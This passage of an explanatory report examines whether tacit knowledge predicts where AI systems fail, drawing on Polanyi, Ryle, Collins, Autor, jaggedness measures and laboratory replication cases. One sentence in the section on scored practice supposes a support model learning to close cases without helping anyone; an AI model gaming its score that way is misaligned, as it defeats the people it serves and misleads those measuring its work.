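# Tacit knowledge as a predictor of where capable AI systems fail

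## What tacit knowledge is, and why AI abilities are uneven

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person can do or judge, but that the person has not put into words or cannot fully express. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which somebody has stated well enough for a stranger to use, such as a railway timetable or a good recipe. Philosophers drew the distinction in the 1940s and 1950s. Sociologists of science took it up in the 1970s, when they found that a published description was often not enough for another laboratory to make an experiment work.

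People have recently begun to use the idea of tacit knowledge to predict where AI systems will fail. Today's most capable systems learned much of what they can do from text, so a natural guess is that they will do worst at skills that people never put into text. That guess may well be wrong, and it needs careful wording to be testable.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a face they know from a thousand or even a million others, usually without knowing how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical paper on the later literature, points out that "cannot tell" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can say the whole thing all at once, or that nobody could ever say it. The difference matters for forecasting what a machine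 can learn from text, because somebody may later write down what nobody has said so far.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that. Knowing that Turin is in Italy is knowing a fact, while knowing how to swim is being able to do something, and knowing facts doesn't seem to be enough for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of an instructor who points at a swimmer in the pool and tells a learner that this is a way to swim. The learner believes this, and it is true, but the learner may still drown if thrown into the water.

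Ryle also argued that acting intelligently cannot always mean consulting a rule first and then applying it. People can consult a rule cleverly or stupidly, so they would need a second rule for consulting the first, a third for consulting the second, and so on, and they would never get as far as acting. There must therefore be some ability that does not consist in consulting a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* defends Ryle by noting that even following a recipe, which seems the clearest case of going by rules, takes practice and can go wrong.

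Not everyone accepts this. Carl Ginet objected that people often act on facts without consulting them, as when someone turns the doorknob to leave a room. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have argued that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge, grasped in a practical way. Critics reply that "in a practical way" already assumes the ability the theory was meant to explain. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, because neither side thinks that hearing the instructor's sentence is enough to keep someone afloat. But Ryle's argument creates a problem for forecasting. If applying any instruction takes some skill that the instruction leaves out, then every task has a tacit part, even proving theorems, and saying that a task "involves tacit knowledge" doesn't distinguish it from any other. To make a useful claim, a forecaster has to specify what kind of tacit knowledge a task involves,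 and how much.

### Three kinds on one bicycle

The three kinds come from Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, whose book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from writing it down. Riding a bicycle requires all three. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins admits that he had conflated them in all his earlier writing on the subject.

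Relational tacit knowledge is tacit, in Collins's phrase, "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, or the expert may not realise what the other person needs to know. For example, the chain on a borrowed bicycle might jump unless the rider stops pushing on the pedals for a moment before changing gear. The owner could explain this in one sentence, but may not think to mention it after years of doing it automatically.

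Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the workings of a body and its senses. One example is balancing on a bicycle, which riders do without being able to say how. According to Polanyi's rough explanation, the rider has to steer towards the side on which the bicycle is tipping, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of tilt. The curve must therefore be wider at higher speeds and tighter at greater tilts. No human can ride by calculating this curve, though Collins remarked that a robot with quicker reactions perhaps could. He holds that science can in principle put somatic knowledge into words, even if the words don't help a learner.

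Collective tacit knowledge is judgement that people acquire by living in a community and keep current only by taking part in it. One example is knowing how to ride a bicycle in traffic. In a passage in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Collins observes that the unspoken conventions of the road change with place, time and culture. A cyclist who moves from Amsterdam to Naples can still balance but has to learn the traffic again. Collins thinks this is the only kind of tacit knowledge that nobody can make explicit, though he adds "as far as we can foresee", since some genius may yet explain how societies work. He is less guarded about machines, and in the same passage calls the conventions of traffic "unknowable to any entity but humans".

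That looks too strong. Chicago Reference's summary of the book lists the rules of language as another example of collective knowledge, and chatbots handle those rules very well. They have picked up at least a community's grammar and way of talking, and may have picked up its judgement too.

Few real tasks involve only one kind of tacit knowledge. Collins argues that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who in every case needs time with somebody who already knows. Much of a martial artist's skill is in the body, for example, but beating an opponent with a baseball bat is wrong because other martial artists would not accept it. It therefore makes more sense to rate how tacit each step of a task is, rather than a whole field such as carpentry or cell biology, and then look at which steps an AI system gets wrong.

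### Where AI is good and bad in late 2026

An AI system has an uneven capability profile when it does very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. Most writers call such a profile "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to a 2023 study of office workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. That study found that the most obvious predictor, how hard a task seemed to people, did not indicate whether AI could do it.

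As of late 2026, AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, and OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from its ordinary work. The failures have also changed. In 2025, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, researchers at Apple could still get every model they tried to make mistakes on school arithmetic by adding an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis being counted were rather small. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still listed counting objects among the failures, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. But in November, Mollick (2026) wrote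 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness is no longer about simple errors, which makes it harder to describe.

In one trial, Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, as an enjoyable website. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each version in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed out what was wrong. He could not decide whether to blame the model or his own instructions. In Collins's terms, the gap was relational if Mollick had simply left out something he could have said, because a better prompt would then close it. It was collective if the model would have needed an education in what readers of poetry enjoy, which no ordinary prompt could provide.

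Morris and colleagues propose a measure of unevenness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people vary: z = (x − μ)/σ. They cap z at a limit such as ±3 so that one extreme result does not dominate. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all the tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of 0, whether it is better or worse than the average person.

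Their worked example uses two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has z-scores of 1.99 and −1.02, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and the index falls to 0.91, mostly because the visual score rose. Two tasks are far too few to support general claims about either model, and Morris and colleagues mean them only as an illustration. The formula does show that unevenness has meaning only relative to the human pattern of strengths. The index gives only the size of the unevenness, so a theory of where AI fails has to correctly predict the z-score for each task.

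### How a current model comes by its abilities

These systems are large neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts with text such as web pages, books and transcripts of online videos. The network receives a passage with the next word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. In an example from The Yale Review, the passage is "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and the network should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A second program then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable, and the process repeats across an enormous quantity of writing. Many current models also learn from images, and some from video. Software first cuts these into small pieces that the network can process much as it processes words. Images add information that nobody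 has put into words, such as how a carpenter stands at the bench, but they don't show how hard she is pressing.

After that, workers compare several answers to the same request and choose the best, and further training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. The workers don't have to explain their choices, so they can pass on judgements that they could not have put into words.

AI developers added another major stage of training in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), describes how models practise on tasks a computer can score automatically, such as maths and programming puzzles, and develop strategies that look to people like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. Nobody has to write these strategies out for them. According to heise online, improvements increasingly come from such refinement after the initial training.

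Most of what goes into a model is still text, but "trained on text" has become a loose description. A model may also learn a skill that is in no book from pictures or from the choices of its human graders, and it can work out some skills by trial and error. Anyone who guesses that AI will fail at unwritten skills has to account for all of these ways of learning.

### What a predictor has to do

A task's tacitness is how much of the knowledge it requires is missing from any written or recorded source. Tacitness can predict AI failures only if someone rates it before seeing how AI performs on the task. If the rating comes afterward, a failure can be taken as evidence that the task required tacit knowledge, and tacit knowledge can then be used to explain the failure. This circular reasoning fits any result, so it can't predict which tasks AI will fail.

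It is tempting to judge how tacit a task is by whether AI can do it. In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of hundreds of game-like puzzles with no instructions. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that April that an average, untrained person can solve every puzzle, while the leading AI systems had mastered none. At the time, one could reasonably have said that people bring a lot of unwritten knowledge to such games. Before the end of the year, an OpenAI model scored 99.9%. A believer in the tacit explanation can now say that the puzzles were less tacit than they seemed, because nobody had measured how tacit they were in March.

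Part of the circularity comes from Collins's own definitions. One of his four ways of making knowledge explicit is to mechanise it, so a machine that does a task makes the knowledge involved less tacit. He says that if a robot could ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, that aspect of cycling would be "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is a peculiar kind of action at a distance, since the human rider knows exactly what she knew before, whatever the robot does. The definition is a bigger problem for prediction, because if a machine's success makes a task explicit, "machines fail at tacit tasks" can never be false. Phones now recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example of something people know but cannot tell, so by this definition recognising faces is no longer tacit. It is safer to define tacitness by what the record contains, without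 reference to machines.

Rating how tacit a task is, even early on, is useless if every task rates high. A mathematician's sense of which approach is promising is a clear example of tacit knowledge, yet AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems. A scale that rated all skilled work as highly tacit would have correctly predicted failure on Epoch AI's office tasks, but it would also have predicted failure in mathematics.

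The tacit-knowledge explanation also has to account for AI's uneven abilities better than its rivals do. One rival, which follows directly from how models are trained, is that they may be good at whatever a computer can score because that is what they have practised. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, since people who cannot say what makes a result good cannot easily write a program that checks for it. Testing them requires tasks for which they predict different results. Balancing a bicycle is tacit and very easy to score, because the rider either falls off or doesn't. Compiling an index to a large archive takes little tacit knowledge, but nobody can check the index properly without going through the archive again. AI should struggle with the bicycle and do well at the index if tacitness matters more, and the reverse if ease of scoring does.

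Having experts do the rating is risky because they often don't notice the relational knowledge they are using. A better but slower method is to give the task to a competent outsider who has every written and recorded source but nobody to ask, and to note where the outsider gets stuck.

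## The argument from unwritten skill to AI failure, premise by premise

The guess that AI will do worst at unwritten skills rests on a short argument:

1. Some tasks need knowledge that is absent from written sources.
2. AI systems trained mainly on language learn only from such sources.
3. They cannot make up the lack in any other way.
4. Therefore they fail at those tasks.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but "absent from written sources" can mean either that nobody has stated how to do the task or that nobody has left a record of anyone doing it. Few people who write good letters of condolence could explain how they do it, yet thousands of such letters survive, and a model can learn from them without the explanation. If "absent" means unstated, plenty of tasks satisfy the first premise, but the second is false. The second premise is much closer to the truth if "absent"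 means unrecorded, but then far fewer tasks satisfy the first. The argument looks stronger than it is when people switch between the two meanings.

### Why knowledge stays unwritten

Collins provides some evidence for the first premise. He found that scientists could not build a new type of laser if, as Commoncog quotes him, they "used only the information published in scientific papers". *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) gives a sceptical economic reply to findings like this. It argues that people often call knowledge tacit when somebody could write it down but hasn't because it isn't worth the effort.

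Cowan and colleagues' scheme depends on whether a group has a "codebook", meaning an agreed set of terms and rules for interpreting its documents. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* explains the scheme in detail. A team that agrees about its work can go for years without a codebook, until a dispute forces someone to write the rules down. Other groups have one but don't consult it. Researchers in a settled field, for example, may know theirs so well that they never mention it, and an observer who sees no one consult a manual may wrongly conclude that the work relies on tacit knowledge. Cowan and colleagues think that many studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake.

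An AI model may well have read a manual that experts no longer consult. In that case, someone who rated the task by watching the experts would wrongly expect AI to fail.

In the economists' view, whether a group writes down its knowledge depends on costs and benefits. Somebody has to develop the concepts and vocabulary first, then keep them consistent as new material comes in. Kimble reports that this investment should bring increasing returns where the subject is stable, as with a physical process, but that returns don't grow in the same way where it depends on shifting social relations. This reasoning about costs brings the economists close to Collins's view that collective knowledge is the hardest kind to make explicit.

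None of this shows that most tacit knowledge is merely expensive to write down. Cowan and colleagues set aside whatever nobody can articulate as "not very interesting", which may be reasonable in economics but leaves open how much of it there is. Kimble also cites Paul Duguid's objection that readers who need a codebook to understand a message may need another to understand the codebook. Ryle found much the same regress in consulting rules. Writing down part of a practice can also lead people to neglect the rest. Early attempts to manage knowledge at Xerox recorded how the company thought its work should be done but ignored what employees had learned by doing it, which later proved vital.

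The laser case is also hard to explain by the effort of writing things down. The published papers even gave manufacturers' part numbers, so the researchers evidently didn't mind taking trouble. According to Commoncog, the omissions included tiny adjustments that everyone in the laboratory understood and nobody thought important. People can't decide that something is too much trouble to write down if they haven't noticed that they know it.

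The first premise therefore currently holds for some tasks. It would hold for fewer if skills became easier to write down, or if there were a way to identify what experts don't notice about their own skill.

### Polanyi's paradox

For most of the history of computing, the second premise overstated machines' abilities. They mostly didn't learn, from written sources or anything else, because programmers had to tell them what to do. Autor (2014), an economist at MIT, explained in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that programmers have to understand every step of a task before they can make a computer do it, so they cannot program what nobody explicitly understands. He named this limit Polanyi's paradox. His examples of tasks that programmers could not specify for this reason were breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognising a species of bird from a glimpse, writing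 a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis.

Autor saw the effects of the paradox in the American labour market. Computers took over work that follows precise procedures, such as bookkeeping and filing, most of which is in the middle of the pay scale. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Jobs at both ends of the pay scale grew, from management to cleaning and home care. Autor argues that these jobs depend on judgement or adaptability that nobody knew how to program. He grants that trade, offshoring and weaker unions also contributed, so the figures are consistent with the paradox but don't prove it.

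Engineers had two ways around this problem. The first was to change the surroundings so that the machine no longer needed the skill, which Autor calls environmental control. Robots fitted windscreens on assembly lines, for instance, but only human technicians could replace a broken one on a customer's car. In warehouses using the Kiva system, wheeled robots carried whole racks across a level floor, and people did everything that required manual dexterity. Google's experimental car relied on maps that engineers had prepared by hand. If it met an unexpected detour, or a police officer directing traffic, it signalled for a human to take over.

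The alternative was machine learning, in which a program studies examples of a task done well and infers how to do it. An engineer who wants a computer to recognise chairs no longer has to list the features that make something a chair. "Polanyi's Revenge", a 2021 column by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati in Communications of the ACM, describes how AI moved from tasks people can explain to tasks they can do but not explain. Programs played chess long before they could recognise a face, which is roughly the reverse of how babies develop. They learned to recognise faces and voices only once the internet had supplied huge numbers of labelled examples.

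The "revenge" in Kambhampati's title refers to researchers becoming so attached to learning from examples that they ignored rules people could have told the machine. One project trained a system to solve Rubik's cube from billions of examples instead of starting from the puzzle's simple rules. Surgeons' pen marks next to harmless moles easily misled an approved system for detecting skin cancer, though one sentence would have been enough to warn a trainee doctor about them. Part of this complaint no longer holds, because anyone can now give a chatbot a rule in plain words.

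Programs have made very different progress on Autor's four examples since 2014. They can now name birds from photographs and write persuasive paragraphs, which they learned from enormous numbers of photographs and paragraphs. There is no comparable supply of recordings of what a hand feels as it cracks an egg. Nobody could explain any of these skills in 2014, so the lack of an explanation can't account for the difference, but the number of examples people had left behind might.

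*The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) summarises the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers could never drive cars because nobody could lay out a driver's skills as explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so computers can drive without such instructions, though Dreyfus may well have been right that nobody could write them.

Collins acknowledges the change in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024). He explains that his older criticisms were aimed at programs whose rules came from programmers' reflections or from interviews with experts, and that those rules soon went out of date unless somebody kept revising them. Neural networks can find rules for themselves, and he considers their training much closer to the way people absorb a culture. He still rejects the common belief that a model trained on the internet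 has been exposed to all human knowledge, because much of what people know never reaches the internet.

Learning from examples extends beyond words. Lowney (2026) argues in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy* that neural networks also model how bodies acquire habits better than explicit rules do. If that is right, the limit lies in what developers can record and feed into the network, not in how the network learns.

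### Finding unstated rules in recorded work

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. The assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the best agents, and it suggested replies that agents were free to ignore. Agents who had it resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little.

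The assistant may have passed on habits that good agents had never put into words, but it also pointed agents to the company's technical documents. A newcomer who finds the right page faster will resolve more problems without acquiring anyone's tacit knowledge.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to extract the unstated rules directly. They used excerpts from online maths lessons with children in grades one to five. Each excerpt led up to a child's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert would have given. In earlier research, interviewers had asked four expert tutors how they choose a reply and turned their answers into a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 of the excerpts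 to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to list the steps in the experts' thinking.

They then tested the guides on 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each participant saw one guide or none, and replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care. Participants without a guide scored an average of 0.84 points below the experts. The experts' own guide cut the gap to 0.43, and the guide drawn from the conversations cut it to −0.09, or about zero. A guide that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations left a gap of 0.48, so the extra improvement from the conversation-based guide must have come from the record of tutors at work.

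So a model can find something in experts' behaviour that the experts left out of their own account, though what it found in this case is fairly modest. Replies from participants who had the extracted guide were not significantly more useful than replies from those who had the experts' guide. They were more caring, by 0.82 points, perhaps because an early step in the extracted guide was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort. About 60% of the replies written with that guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

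Somebody had already written that advice down. In a separate comparison, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself, using general tips from a college tutoring centre's website. These replies scored about as well overall as those based on the extracted guide, but they were more caring and less useful. The experts seem to have stated most of what made a reply useful, while the college had published the part about kindness. GPT-4o combined the two in one list, which helps a novice but doesn't require it to have uncovered anything deeply hidden.

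The scores may also be unreliable. Replies that GPT-4o wrote without a guide scored within about 0.04 points of the experts' replies on a version of the scale that also counted sounding human. Either a 2024 model was already as good as an expert at answering a child's mistake, or the scale misses part of what experts do. When eight experienced tutors checked a sample of the ratings, their scores correlated with those GPT-4o gave at 0.71 overall, but at only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality that matters most in a test of expertise.

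Support agents and online tutors work by typing, so the transcript contains everything they do for the customer or the child, even if it leaves out their reasons. The two studies are therefore strong evidence against the second premise if "absent" means unstated. They provide little evidence about work that leaves no transcript.

### Practice, recordings and paid experts

Developers also have ways to give AI systems skills that are entirely missing from the written record, and the third premise depends on how well those methods work.

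Practice with scored feedback, which already trains models in maths and programming, needs no expert. A program scores a batch of attempts, the training procedure makes whatever the model did in the better ones more likely, and the model tries again. Collins's example is chess, where a network can play millions of games against itself and surpass every human player in a day or two. The network never sees grandmasters' moves, so it doesn't matter whether grandmasters can explain them.

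The weak point is the score, because a model that practised customer support to maximise the number of closed cases might learn to close cases without helping anyone. Practice also has to be quick and inexpensive to repeat, as it is in chess but not in an experiment that takes three weeks and uses up the samples. Developers can build a simulation to speed things up, but it will lack whatever they don't know about the real experiment, including any relational knowledge that the experimenters forgot to mention.

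Recordings of experts at work supply skill more directly. They capture each situation and what the expert did in it. Training then makes the expert's response more probable in that situation, just as it makes the right next word more probable in a sentence. With enough recordings, the model can often respond sensibly to situations that weren't recorded. Cho and colleagues didn't need to train GPT-4o on the tutoring conversations, because they could include them in the prompt. They found that one to three conversations weren't enough for consistently good guides, and that a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, didn't benefit from the whole set.

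A recording contains only what the equipment picks up. Transcripts leave out tone of voice, and ordinary video leaves out force, temperature and smell. Competent people also rarely have disasters, so recordings may give a model very few examples of how they recover from one. Somebody also has to decide where to point the camera, which is difficult if the experts don't know which of their movements matter.

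When no program can mark the work, developers pay people to judge it. According to Collins, OpenAI did this for ChatGPT and used the graders' rankings to build a "reward model", a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. OpenAI could then train the main model using those predictions as scores, even though the graders had not explained their preferences. Collins quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell on the similar practice of paying people to label pictures: "the performance appears human because it is human".

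Paid judges can teach a model only what they can recognise in the material they are shown. A chef who compares two recipes on a screen hasn't tasted either dish, and a surgeon who ranks two descriptions of an operation is judging the descriptions rather than the operation. Rankings also reflect the views of particular people at a particular time. If a profession's standards change, the model keeps the old preferences until someone pays for new rankings.

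The three methods have different gaps, so a skill that one method misses may be learned through another. Video shows little of how a cyclist balances, but a fall is easy to score. No program can score a doctor's bedside manner, but patients and other doctors can recognize it. All three methods would fail only on a task that is unrecorded, hard to score and hard for experts to judge. Deciding which of two young researchers to hire may be such a task, because the results take ten years to come in, referees leave the most revealing information out of their letters, and experienced colleagues disagree.

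A machine can also succeed without having the skill. The first premise assumes that a task requires whatever knowledge people need to do it. Dreyfus predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess, because grandmasters take in the board as a whole in a way nobody can fully explain. As Collins recalls, computers only had to calculate a little further ahead than before and combine this with estimates of how strong a position was, so they won without seeing the board as grandmasters do. Environmental control works similarly, since a robot that moves shelves across a flat floor doesn't need a picker's hands.

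The argument now supports a forecast about likelihood rather than the proof it originally offered. AI is more likely to fail at a task if people have left few records of it, if attempts are slow or hard to score, and if the task cannot be done without the missing skill. This forecast shares much with the rival explanation based on ease of scoring, since it gives little reason to expect that AI will continue to lack a tacit skill that is easy to score.

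### Hands or communities

People who expect tacit knowledge to hold AI back are usually thinking of manual skills. This popular version of the argument is behind the common advice that a plumber's job is safer than a lawyer's. It resembles the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers can more easily match adults at intelligence tests than one-year-olds at perception and movement. Autor thought Polanyi's paradox explained why. People invented logic and arithmetic as formal tools, so the rules are already explicit, but seeing and grasping evolved, and engineers have to work out from scratch how they are done.

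Collins, by contrast, wants to "remove some of the mystery" from tacit knowledge, as Knowledge Problem quotes him, and sees only the collective kind as a lasting obstacle to machines. He softened that view a little in 2024, when he allowed that models might one day acquire something equivalent to a child's early upbringing if they came to understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

The two versions disagree most clearly about desk work. Collins points out that a hard part of science is knowing which few of the many published papers to study. Researchers choose among these texts without using their hands, but they learn how to choose by belonging to the field. A language model should manage this on the popular version, but on Collins's it should choose badly even if it writes fluently about every paper. Threading a needle is the opposite case. It relies entirely on touch and eyesight,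 no community's conventions affect it, and any bystander can see whether the thread went through. The popular version predicts lasting failure here, while Collins's account allows for success once a machine has good enough fingers and enough practice.

Relational knowledge doesn't help to decide between them, since both versions predict that the failure will end when somebody supplies the missing detail.

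| Kind of tacit knowledge | How an AI system could acquire it | What Collins's account predicts | What the popular version predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Somebody states the missing detail, or it shows up in recordings of the work | Failures in unfamiliar workplaces, which end once the system has the detail | The same |
| Somatic | Scored practice with a robot body, and recordings that include force and touch | Failures that shrink as bodies, sensors and practice improve | The most stubborn failures, lasting long after AI has mastered desk work |
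| Collective | Text and paid judges supply a partial version that goes out of date; the rest would require taking part in the community | Lasting failures even at a desk, worst where conventions are local or changing | Few failures, because communities put so much of their judgement into text |

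## Knowledge nobody wrote down: evidence from laboratory replication

Scientists test for tacit knowledge, usually without meaning to, whenever they try to repeat an experiment from another laboratory's published description. They have the general skills of the field, so if they get stuck, the paper may well have left something out. The missing information is often relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could have stated but didn't. An AI model that has read the same paper also lacks those details.

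### A laser nobody could build from the literature

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere, because electricity tends to cross dense gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly through it. The "transversely excited atmospheric" laser, or TEA laser, avoided this by sending current across the tube in pulses too short for an arc to form. Anyone who had already built one could build another of the simplest type in a few days.

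*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had a TEA laser or were trying to make one, and interviewed people at each. He later interviewed their contacts in North America. It was easy to tell who had succeeded because, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

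Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. A single visit was often not enough, and people went home, failed and asked again. Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed. Another group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get a beam out of it and gave up.

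Some of this was ordinary secrecy. The universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A common tactic was to answer every question but volunteer nothing, which kept information from visitors who didn't know what to ask. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first. The article that listed manufacturers' part numbers was a late exception, but one American laboratory still began by phoning its authors to check the measurements, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

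The laboratories with working lasers also didn't know which details mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. But a British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. The missing knowledge was that builders could ignore the advice about precision.

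The best-known detail is the lead, the wire that connected a large capacitor to the top electrode. A longer lead has more inductance, which means it opposes changes in current more strongly, so the capacitor discharges more slowly. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, because that was what they had seen. Collins told Physics Today that people hadn't understood the importance of the lead's inductance, so they could copy the solution before they could explain it.

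He told that story half a century later, but his 1974 article has a similar one about a transformer. An experienced member of the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser depended on its transformer's inductance, which people had thought insignificant.

Seven laboratories is a small sample, and Collins conceded that he had probably picked a field unusually favourable to his argument. The field was new, so nobody had learned its tricks as a student, and much of the skill was visible in the equipment. He also noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser. A good enough group could apparently work out for itself what it couldn't learn from reading, a possibility that matters for AI systems that can run experiments.

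### The Russian sapphire measurements

In the second case, a crucial detail was already in print. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire has an extremely high quality factor, or Q, which measures how long an object rings after being struck. This interested physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors because mirrors with a high Q add less noise. Q = πfτ, where f is the vibration's frequency and τ is the time its amplitude takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the highest Russian figure, 4 × 10⁸, implies a τ of about 53 minutes.

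Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a quality factor (Q) above about 5 × 10⁷ in sapphire, which would mean a ringdown time of less than seven minutes. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group succeeded.

The experimenter hangs a sapphire crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and uses a laser to track how the vibration dies away. But energy leaks into the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and every leak makes the sapphire seem to lose energy faster than it does.

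In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they didn't measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting a Q above 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another piece, and after working 90 hours in a week, they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

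Much of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov was practical. He used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the time spent pumping out air. He hung the crystal from fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire the group had been using. He greased the silk with lard or with the oil on his skin, running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some of the Glasgow physicists had suitable skin, and their notebook included entries about switching from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

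Braginsky and two colleagues had already written in a 1985 book that a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal was important, and had given pork fat as an example. The book also had a diagram with a very short thread, though Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a rough sketch. The Glasgow group had been using a commercial laboratory grease. A language model trained on that book might well have given the sentence about pork fat no more weight than the sentences around it.

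Collins thinks there is no vocabulary for exactly how much grease to use. One Glasgow experimenter could tell whether there was enough by looking at the band it left on the crystal, and on one run judged that there was not quite enough. Weighing the thread before and after greasing might have given a usable number.

Collins identifies five kinds of reasons why such knowledge fails to pass from one laboratory to another. He later grouped the first four under relational tacit knowledge.

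| Collins's category | Why the knowledge doesn't pass | Example | What could put it on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing | A decision to publish, or more space |
| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different variables, so the learner doesn't know what to ask | The short thread in the sapphire experiment | The two sides watch each other work and write down the differences |
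| Ostensive | Words and pictures don't convey it, but pointing or handling does | How much grease is enough | Possibly measurements or better recordings |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without realising that it matters | The raised capacitor | A scientific explanation, or a recording that happens to include it |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, and perhaps nobody could ever find out | Speaking grammatically | Many examples, as with language models and grammar |

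The fifth category played no major part in the sapphire case, because the Russian and Scottish physicists already shared a scientific culture. The categories also overlap. Collins puts the choice of thread and the clamping under three of them, so people who use the list to rate tasks are likely to disagree.

### Missing details in 193 cancer experiments

Lasers and sapphire are only two cases, and Collins chose them. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology gives a better idea of how common missing details are. Its organisers selected 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012, and tried to write a full plan for repeating each one. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that they could not write a full plan for any of the experiments from the original paper alone.

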